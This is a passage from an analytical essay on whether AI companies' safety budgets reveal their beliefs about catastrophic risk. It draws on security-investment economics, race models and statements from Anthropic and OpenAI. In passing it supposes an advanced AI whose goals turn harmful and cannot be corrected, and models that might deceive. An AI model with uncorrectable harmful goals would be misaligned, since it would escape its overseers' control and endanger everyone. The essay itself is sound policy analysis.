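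In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, a company uses 4 percent of its compute for research without capability benefits, another 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, and 64 percent for capability research. The company could report its safety share as 4 percent of all compute, as 6 percent of research compute, or as 8 percent of all compute with the classifiers included. Dean and Larsen want companies to describe a random sample of the projects they have classed as non-capability work, perhaps 30 at a time, so that outsiders can judge the labels. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent used for research without capability benefits in their example. Auditors could then detect a huge hidden training run, but not whether a safety program had doubled.

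### Publications, staff and grades

Outsiders can at least count the research that developers publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts began in 2016, the Anthropic posts in 2021 and the DeepMind papers in 2023, and all three sets ended in 2025. Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each item as safety or not safety, whichever was more likely, and used these labels to estimate how each company's safety share changed over time rather than to calculate one overall percentage.

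OpenAI's share was rising, and Finke thought the company did much better than its reputation suggested. DeepMind's share appeared lower than the other two but was improving slightly. Anthropic's had a "very robust downwards trend", which surprised Finke, who suggested that people looking only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, even though Finke had set them by a fairly lenient standard.

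Finke had doubts about the whole count, which treats a post on a company's front page and a paper in an index as equal. Finke also noted that Anthropic's safety share might have fallen only because its product teams had started to publish more. On a discussion forum, one reader of Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed to add it in a second version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share without showing anything about its work on language models.

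The same reader raised an objection that is harder to fix. Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but they have much less reason to hide safety research. A count of publications therefore probably overstates the safety share at every company, most of all at the most secretive ones. If OpenAI stopped publishing capability research, its measured safety share would rise even if no researcher changed jobs. The count is weak evidence about spending, and its trends are as likely to reflect changes in what companies publish as changes in what they spend.

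A count of safety staff would include people whose work never appears in public. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a database that covers developers' staff and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. An observer could count the openings for safety researchers in the archive. That would show whom the companies want to hire, not who works there, and a post that stays open for months may mean only that qualified people are scarce. Staff are also hard to classify, because an engineer may spend the morning on a jailbreak and the afternoon on making the model faster.

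The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. Finke called the index a much better version of the publication count. The index draws partly on a questionnaire. In *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), the institute asks the company to describe its situation at the time of answering and warns that it will publish every response, so companies know that customers and critics will read their answers. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since in 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

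More importantly for inferring beliefs from spending, the index grades what companies do rather than what they spend on it. A rule protecting employees who report dangers may be very valuable and cost almost nothing, while a company could spend a billion dollars on safety research that fails and have little to show for it. Two developers with the same grade may therefore have very different budgets, so a grade cannot replace a budget when estimating how large a developer believes the risk is.

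### Shares that outsiders have proposed

Some researchers have proposed how much developers should spend on safety. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Dean and Larsen would instead restrict capability research. In their example of a company under a slowdown, capability research falls to 20 percent of compute and customers get 51 percent. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence.

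Anthropic's 6 percent can't be compared directly with the proposed third, because the proposal is for budgets, which include salaries, while Anthropic measured only compute. The proposal's term "ethical use" could also cover much that Anthropic left out. In the invented budget above, the developer met the target of a third under the widest definition of safety and missed it by a factor of ten under the narrowest. A law that set a minimum share without defining safety work would mostly change how companies label their existing work.

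Gan models a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, and asks where the compute for more safety research should come from. Gan marks these shares as assumed, though readers could mistake the 5 percent for a finding. Gan cites Anthropic's 6 percent only as a comparison, and that figure is a share of research compute, while Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute. The hypothetical developer gives safety 9 percent of its research compute, a larger share than Anthropic did in the week measured.

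The assumption affects Gan's results. If customers could use all the compute freed once capability research is complete, it would be cheaper to take extra safety compute from customers at a starting safety share of 5 percent, but from capability research at a starting share of 18 percent.

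## Calculating the belief that a budget implies

Suppose an observer knew exactly what a developer spent on safety. To turn that figure into a credence, she would need a model of how the developer chose it. The simplest model has four quantities:

- *p* is the developer's credence in a catastrophe if it spends nothing on safety.
- *L* is its private loss, the part of the catastrophe's cost that it counts.
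- *s* is its spending on safety.
- *k* is the amount of spending that divides the risk by *e*, a mathematical constant of about 2.7.

The last quantity, *k*, measures how expensive safety is. If *k* is 10 billion dollars, spending 10 billion cuts a 20 percent risk to 7.4 percent, and another 10 billion cuts it to 2.7 percent. Each 10 billion removes the same share of the remaining risk, so it removes fewer percentage points than the 10 billion before it. Spending *s* reduces the risk from *p* to *p* × exp(−*s*/*k*), where exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets.

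A developer that cares only about expected costs adds the loss it still expects from a catastrophe to the price of its safety work:

total cost = *p* × *L* × exp(−*s*/*k*) + *s*

It then chooses the *s* that makes the total smallest. One more dollar of safety spending costs a dollar and lowers the expected loss by (*p* × *L*/*k*) × exp(−*s*/*k*) dollars, which is the slope of the first term. The developer gains by spending more for as long as that saving exceeds a dollar. Since each dollar saves less than the one before, it should stop when the saving is exactly one dollar:

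(*p* × *L*/*k*) × exp(−*s*/*k*) = 1

An observer who sees *s* can rearrange this to find *p*:

*p* = (*k*/*L*) × exp(*s*/*k*)

The *implied credence* is the credence that would make the observed budget the best choice. The reliability of the formula for it depends on whether the five premises of the basic argument are true.

### One budget, many credences

Take a developer that spends 0.5 billion dollars on safety and counts a loss of 1,000 billion. Both are round numbers for illustration. The implied credence then depends entirely on how expensive the developer thinks safety is:

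| Spending that divides the risk by *e* (*k*) | Implied credence if it spent nothing | Risk left after spending 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| $0.5 billion | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 1.05% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 10.05% | 10% |

In the bottom row, safety is so expensive that half a billion dollars removes only about half a percent of the risk. That reduction is worth paying for only if the initial risk is large. If *k* were just under 1,000 billion, the developer would have to be almost certain of catastrophe to spend anything.

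The top row, where safety is very cheap, is less intuitive. Half a billion dollars there divides the risk by *e* five times, which leaves less than a hundredth of it. A developer that still thought its last dollar was well spent must have believed the risk was sizeable before it spent anything.

The lowest implied credence lies between these cases. As *k* increases, the implied credence changes at a rate of (1/*L*) × exp(*s*/*k*) × (1 − *s*/*k*). This is negative while *k* is smaller than *s* and positive once *k* is larger, so the minimum comes where *k* equals *s*. At that point exp(*s*/*k*) is simply *e*, and so, whatever the value of *k*:

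*p* ≥ *e* × *s*/*L*

The spending of the developer in the table implies a credence of at least 0.14 percent but sets no useful upper limit. Someone who thinks that safety spending shows real concern can use this minimum if they are willing to assume a value for *L*. To argue instead that low spending shows disbelief, one needs an upper limit, which requires restricting the range of *k*. If there were good evidence that the developer believed *k* was between 0.5 and 10 billion dollars, its credence could be no higher than about 1 percent. But the remarks by Anthropic staff about the lack of a plan suggest a higher *k*, which would raise that limit.

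A developer might also spend nothing, which is its best choice whenever *p* is below *k*/*L*, because even the first dollar would then save less than a dollar. With *k* at 100 billion, a developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 9 percent would spend nothing on safety.

Critics can fairly reply that the bottom row requires a coincidence, because only a narrow range of credences produces a small budget. With *k* at 100 billion, the best budget is zero at a credence of 10 percent, half a billion at 10.05 percent and 9.5 billion at 11 percent. This reply is weakened by the similar coincidence required for a credence of 0.16 percent with *k* at 1 billion, since that developer would spend 2.3 billion at 1 percent. A small budget is least surprising in this model if safety work is so cheap that the developer has nearly run out of useful things to buy.

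The implied credence is the risk the developer would expect if it did no safety work, whereas public estimates like Amodei's presumably allow for the work that companies will do. The remaining risk in the right-hand column is a better match for those estimates. It always equals *k*/*L*, and the budget sets no minimum for it. A leader in the top row could truthfully call the risk one in ten thousand, even though the budget implies a risk of 1.5 percent without safety work.

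The spending and the credence must also cover the same period. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe within ten years, and the developer plans to spend $500 million in each of those years, then *s* is $5 billion and the floor rises to 1.4 percent. Comparing the ten-year risk with a one-year budget would set the floor ten times too low.

### How far to trust the floor

The floor is a version of a well-known result about computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect something like a customer list from a breach. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, so a company that spends *s* must think *p* is at least *e* × *s*/*L*.

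The limit is lower for many curves. In the simplest curve of the first family, if a given amount of spending halves the risk, twice that amount cuts it to a third and three times that amount cuts it to a quarter. For this curve, the best spending is at most 25 percent of the expected loss. If AI safety worked like this, the floor in the example would be 0.2 percent instead of 0.14 percent.

Gordon and Loeb also found that zero spending can be a sign of very high risk. In their second family of curves, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With a possible loss of 400,000 dollars and one setting for how well security works, a company should pay for protection only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. An outsider who saw it spend nothing couldn't tell whether it believed the chance was below that range or above it.

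The 37 percent rule depends on several conditions. Each extra dollar must reduce the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The company must also be *risk-neutral*, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. And it must have no fixed costs, such as a secure testing facility that it has to build before its safety staff can start useful work. Fixed costs raise the best total budget, so the same budget is compatible with a lower credence.

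The rule still holds if money can remove only part of the risk, but it then applies only to that part. If a developer thinks its work can affect only half of the danger, perhaps because the other half comes from rivals, the minimum total risk that its budget implies it believes in doubles.

Risk neutrality is the most troublesome condition for AI. Gordon and Loeb restricted their model to moderate losses and excluded catastrophes, because people facing ruin will usually pay more than the average outcome would justify. A developer that dreads catastrophe might therefore spend half a billion dollars even if its credence were below 0.14 percent. An observer could allow for this by using a larger *L*, but would have to guess how much larger.

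Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37 percent was the limit for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it wasn't. For threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum, he found curves where the best spending comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, the best spending could approach 100 percent. In that extreme case, every dollar removes almost the same number of percentage points until the risk is gone, so a company should pay to remove all of it even if that costs only slightly less than the expected loss.

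The 37 percent limit fails here because each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before. It holds wherever that share stays the same or shrinks. Later mathematical work extended the limit to a large class of curves, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a managers' guide to the model.

Nobody knows which kind of curve describes AI safety. If the work is like testing a product for flaws, with each round finding fewer, the 37 percent rule is plausible. If alignment is more like a single problem that researchers either solve or don't, the last few dollars may provide most of the protection and the rule may fail. The cautious choice is to use *s*/*L* as the floor on the implied probability, which is 0.05 percent in the example. This assumes only that a risk-neutral developer with no other motive won't pay more for protection than its entire expected loss.

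Safeguards against misuse add another difficulty because criminals can respond to them. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also decides how much to invest. In that case, the defender should generally spend much more than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts. An observer who left out the attacker would therefore overestimate how vulnerable the defender thought it was before spending.

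### Safety work that earns money

So far the developer has had only one reason to spend. Now suppose that each dollar of safety work also brings in *b* dollars of profit, for instance because customers prefer a more reliable model. A dollar of safety then really costs 1 − *b* dollars, and the developer should stop spending when the next dollar saves that much:

(*p* × *L*/*k*) × exp(−*s*/*k*) = 1 − *b*

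The implied credence and its floor shrink by the same factor, so the floor becomes (1 − *b*) × *e* × *s*/*L*. In the example, it falls from 0.14 percent to 0.07 percent if half the money comes back, and to 0.014 percent if nine-tenths does. The floor approaches zero as *b* approaches 1, because a developer that gets all its money back would do the work even if it thought catastrophe impossible.

The calculation depends on the return on the last dollar, which may be much lower than the average return. Suppose a company's first 100 million dollars of safety work wins large contracts, but its final 100 million earns back only a fifth of its cost. The whole program might be profitable, yet the company could have made more money by stopping earlier. Continuing would still suggest some other motive, and if that motive was fear of catastrophe, the floor on the company's implied belief would be four-fifths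 of the original one.

An observer would therefore learn more from the projects a developer would cut first than from its safety budget as a whole. If the first project cut would be a popular product feature, even a very large budget may imply almost nothing about the developer's beliefs about catastrophe. If it would be research with no commercial use, *b* is close to zero.

### How much society should spend

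Economists have used similar models to estimate what a whole society should spend, and their answers are far larger than any developer's budget. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person.

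That is the value of removing the risk completely, so Jones then allows for safety work that is only partly effective. In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives at the end of a fixed period. The risk falls with spending along the same exponential curve as in the developer's model, except that some of it cannot be removed.

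In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would get rid of half of that removable part. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. She should still devote 15.8 percent of GDP to safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

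| Change to the main case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The person also values a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

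The best budget falls if safety work becomes either less or more effective. This pattern is also why one developer's budget was consistent with safety work being either very cheap or very expensive.

Jones chose the figures for effectiveness himself because there is no evidence to estimate them from. To allow for this, he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. But in 33.1 percent of them, spending nothing was best, usually because the risk was small and safety work did little to reduce it. So even someone whose own life is at stake can have good reason to spend nothing on a risk she believes is real.

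Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach still larger numbers by asking instead whether a benevolent planner, deciding on behalf of humanity, would build AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their main case, this AI takes over most important decisions and makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, compared with 1.75 percent without it. But it may also kill everyone, either at once because its goals conflict with human welfare, or decades later because its goals have become harmful and nobody can correct them.

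The planner's tolerance for this risk depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming extremely rich. Growiec and Prettner consider it realistic that there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives. In that case, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the maximum acceptable risk rises to 45 percent. Both figures assume the planner discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year.

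Growiec and Prettner then suppose the AI will arrive anyway, and calculate how much consumption people should be willing to give up to make it perfectly safe. They use the second assumption about wealth, because under the first the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. To remove a 1 percent immediate risk and a further 1 percent risk of extinction fifty years later, they should give up at least 10 percent a year, and 25 percent in the main case, where growth is 30 percent.

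The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because the economy would be growing so fast. With growth of 30 percent a year, someone who gives up a quarter of her consumption is never more than about a year behind where she would otherwise have been.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in safety is "colossal". They show that perfect safety would be worth an enormous amount of money, but perfect safety isn't available, and they don't model what safety work can achieve. Jones's model is a better guide to actual spending because it includes the effectiveness of safety work, even though he had to assume the numbers.

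### Private loss and social loss

Even if society should spend 8 percent of GDP on a 1 percent risk, a company that spends much less may still believe in the risk, because its budget is far smaller than GDP. The roughly 50 billion dollars that OpenAI committed to computing power for 2026 is less than a fifth of 1 percent of American GDP, so even a company that spent everything it had on safety would fall far short of Jones's average.

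The losses also differ, because Jones and the planner count harm to everyone, whereas a company may count only its own losses. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company worth 500 billion dollars causes 10,000 billion dollars of damage, it can go bankrupt, and other people will bear the remaining 9,500 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of Gordon and Loeb's model that separately counts the harm a breach does to other organizations and individuals, and adds it to the company's own loss.

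Suppose the company puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks that spending 20 billion dollars on safety would divide it by *e*. If it counts only its own loss of 500 billion, its best safety budget is about 4.5 billion. If it also counted outsiders' losses, for a total of 10,000 billion, it would spend about 64 billion. An observer who saw the smaller budget and wrongly assumed that the company counted everyone's losses would calculate a credence of 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the company's actual 5 percent.

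Jones's own assumptions about effectiveness make the gap far wider. If spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, *k* is roughly 40 trillion dollars for the United States. A company that valued its loss from a catastrophe at 1 trillion dollars should then spend nothing on safety, even if it were certain the catastrophe would happen, while a typical American should want the country to spend 15.8 percent of GDP to reduce a 1 percent risk. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in them, and suggests that a tax on AI chips might pay for safety research.

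Limited liability does not protect shareholders from extinction, which would kill them too. But a company's private loss may still be a tiny fraction of the total loss. A company that counted only the lives of its 5,000 employees, at $10 million each, would put its loss at $50 billion. At the same rate, the lives of all Americans are worth more than $3,000 trillion.

A safety budget of $500 million would imply that a company puts the risk at 2.7 percent or more if it counts only its employees. If it counts every American, the minimum would be 0.00004 percent, because even a tiny chance of so large a loss is enough to justify the money. If a company's leaders care little about outsiders, the same spending is therefore much better evidence that they fear the risk.

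Low spending is harder to explain at a company whose leaders do care about everyone. If they put the risk at 10 percent, count every American life, and think 10 billion dollars would divide the risk by *e*, they should want to spend about 104 billion dollars on safety. In the model, spending half a billion would fit the same views of the risk and the lives at stake only if they thought dividing the risk by *e* cost about 335 trillion dollars, or about 31 million. If they think neither and the model is right, then either they don't believe or value what they say they do, or something is keeping them from spending what they would like.

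## Why a developer that fears disaster may still spend little

Many critics think AI developers spend little on safety because their leaders do not believe their own warnings. *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026) compares the heads of the big AI companies to an airline's chief executive who tells passengers that any plane might fall out of the sky, that nobody can estimate the odds, and that the company's profits depend on the trip. The essay asks why they are "still selling tickets" if they see a realistic chance of catastrophe.

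Critics made a similar complaint in July 2026, after more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. They said the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop on their own. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said this objection had merit.

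Written out, the sceptic's argument is:

1. People who believed that their product might kill everyone would stop making it, or would spend most of their money on making it safe.
2. AI developers do neither.
3. So their leaders do not believe it.

The second step is true as far as anyone can tell. No leading developer has stopped, and by its own figure, Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its research compute to safety. Countries have also paid far more to avoid smaller risks. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Musk's estimate of the risk from AI is more than thirty times that mortality risk.

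The first step of the argument is doubtful. An airline can keep its passengers safe by grounding its planes, but an AI developer that stops work leaves everyone, including its own staff, exposed to the risk from its rivals' systems.

### Racing with open eyes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's choice of *s* sets the risk for everyone, because its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

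A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

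- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI is safe with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. The benefit is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when further cuts would hurt them as much as help them. This happens at *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80 percent risk.

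Every team in this model knows exactly how large the risk is. The teams that take the fewest precautions also expect disaster with the highest probability, because their own choices make it more likely. An observer who inferred from their few precautions that they had little fear of disaster would therefore be wrong.

But the result depends heavily on enmity, which is how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. If the teams thought it only a tenth as bad, up to ten of them could race with complete precautions and no risk. Someone who fears extinction should think most rivals' success much less bad than extinction. The race therefore explains a fearful leader's lack of caution only if the leader dreads a rival's victory, expects the rival to be reckless, or cares about little besides winning.

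*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI is no longer worth the risk.

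In an invented example, a firm would gain $30 billion from being first and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, which has a 40 percent chance of happening. The expected value of achieving AGI is then 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100, or minus $22 billion. If nobody else were building it, the firm would stay out. But if a rival will build it anyway at the same risk, staying out leaves the firm with an expected loss of $40 billion, while joining with an even chance of winning reduces that loss to $31 billion. Dziuda writes in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

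Not every race model supports the developers' defenders. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two selfish firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the leading firm's capability moves further ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms may race forever, but if it is high enough, they eventually slow down even without government intervention. In this model, firms that never slowed down would be giving some evidence that they thought the risk was low. That evidence is weaker if the firms can hide their capabilities, because restraint is then harder to sustain.

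Laboratory evidence gives some support to both sides. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, and players tended to copy their opponent's last move. But players chose unsafe development less often when their own risk was highest.

### Two companies that both believe in the risk

Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 100 billion dollars. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if neither spends heavily on safety, 12 percent if one does, and 4 percent if both do. Safety work takes time, so if only one company spends heavily, its faster rival gets 90 billion dollars of the market. Otherwise they split it equally. A catastrophe destroys the market and costs each company another 100 billion dollars.

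If both are fast, each has an 80 percent chance of gaining 50 billion dollars and a 20 percent chance of losing 100 billion, which averages 20 billion. The other results follow in the same way:

| A company's own choice | Its expected result if the rival is careful | Its expected result if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $44 billion | −$3 billion |
| Fast | $67 billion | $20 billion |

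Each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both underspend on safety, even though neither doubts the 20 percent figure, and each expects 20 billion dollars when it could have had 44 billion.

The trap depends on how much of the catastrophe the companies count. Being careful costs a company about 31 billion dollars in expected revenue and lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. If the further loss were above 390 billion dollars instead of 100 billion, each company would do better to be careful even if its rival were fast. At the 10 million dollars per life that American agencies use, 390 billion dollars equals only 39,000 lives. A leader who counted every American life would give up the 31 billion even if doing so lowered the risk by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

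Competition for profit can explain low spending at a company that considers mainly its own losses. It can explain low spending by leaders who say they care about everyone only if they also believe that holding back would do almost nothing to lower the risk, or would raise it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own probability of doom and see how it changes the payoffs of racing.

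Individual employees can believe more easily than companies can that their own choices barely affect the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but thinks that resigning would hardly change the odds. Staying brings a very large salary and time with important people. One engineer among thousands may well be right that resigning would change little, but the chief executive of a leading developer has much more influence over the odds.

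In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examined how strong the contest between developers would have to be to explain their speed. Gan modelled three labs that put half of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6 percent. Less than a tenth of the incentive needed to move at the labs' pace comes from impatience and from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates, so the rest has to come from the prize for arriving first.

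But Gan assumed the speed and calculated how valuable a head start would have to be to produce it, without measuring that value. The calculation would have given the same value if real developers were racing for some other reason, such as disbelief in the risk. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, the labs in the model would race at least as fast as Gan assumed even with no prize for coming first.

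### What developers say about going alone

Amodei's essays on pacing rely on this kind of reasoning. In September 2026 he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He said Anthropic would act alone in admitting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access like an employee's, who check its safety practices and report incidents. But he said limits on speed, which Anthropic wanted everyone to adopt, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and eventually agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

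In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. Only the first is about a race, so a leader who believes the other two would keep developing AI to some extent even without competitors.

Anthropic took the same position in its S-1, the filing for its sale of shares. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. About six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that developers must pursue this process "very carefully, if at all". The two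 statements are hard to reconcile, but they are what one would expect from a company that feared both the process and losing the race.

In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger called the theory that extinction warnings are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old and predate both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the chief executives are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally doubt that anything can. The age of the concerns shows that the companies did not invent them, but is weaker evidence that today's executives share them.

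### Telling an excuse from a constraint

Competition can also be a convenient excuse. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a promise to slow down only if every other leading lab verifiably does so "never has to be kept", because one of them never will. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause, and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, defended the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". Tech Trenches suspects the company of presenting its own broken promise as a fact about the industry, but admits having no proof that this was the intent.

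Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader has room to be careful. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, when all teams can see one another's capabilities, the front-runner's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team twice as far ahead takes twice the precautions, up to complete safety. A developer constrained by rivals should therefore use a growing lead to take more precautions, such as testing a finished model for longer, whereas one that is making excuses would use it to get further ahead. Anthropic would be hard to judge this way in late 2026, since Mowshowitz thinks it lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter.

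A race is also no reason to skip precautions that barely slow development. Amodei has promised one such precaution, embedded evaluators, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which makes it harder for him to blame the lack of either if OpenAI fails to act.

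Support for binding rules is more informative, as long as the rules would restrain the person supporting them. A leader trapped in a race should want a law that slows everyone. In the example, both companies would gain 24 billion dollars if someone forced them to be careful. A leader who privately thinks the danger is imaginary would lose from such a law, unless it hurt competitors more. In June 2026 Amodei backed government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals go further and include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Those limits would restrict the loop at the center of Anthropic's own business plan, so he would be unlikely to propose them if he were only pretending to be afraid.

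Even so, a developer risks little by asking for a law that has no chance of passing. Its support would be stronger evidence if it continued when a bill was close to becoming law, and if the developer accepted limits on the models it was training at the time. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is a poor test of this. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company could sign it whether or not it wanted to slow down.

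The claim that slowing down alone would be useless is also open to some doubt. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* reports that many people took Anthropic's wish for a general pause as "lip service". It calls the company's reasoning plausible but raises the possibility that Musk would cooperate if somebody became serious about pausing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Still, for a leader who counts everyone's lives, even a small reduction in risk would justify a large sacrifice.

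### When more money would buy little

Developers might also spend little because they have nothing good to spend more on. Amodei says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a developer with no competitors could have been terrified in 2023 and still have had a small research budget.

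If a shortage of ideas or researchers is holding spending back, budgets should rise as models become more worth studying. Developers should also have trouble filling safety jobs, and should pay to train new researchers or support outside groups. There is some evidence of a shortage of ideas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the company's plans for coping with loss of control and automated AI research as "less developed" than its other plans and in need of much more work across the field.

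Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A shortage of things to study is therefore a much worse excuse for low safety spending in 2026 than it was in 2023. Researchers may still be scarce, but a company with over a hundred billion dollars in cash can offer to train more.

Returns to extra spending could also fall steeply without reaching zero. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute of its own, and that quadrupling the share of compute for safety research makes knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast. Under these assumptions, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research actually produces results. Most of the danger would remain, but to anyone who counted the whole loss from a catastrophe,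 the reduction would be worth far more than it cost.

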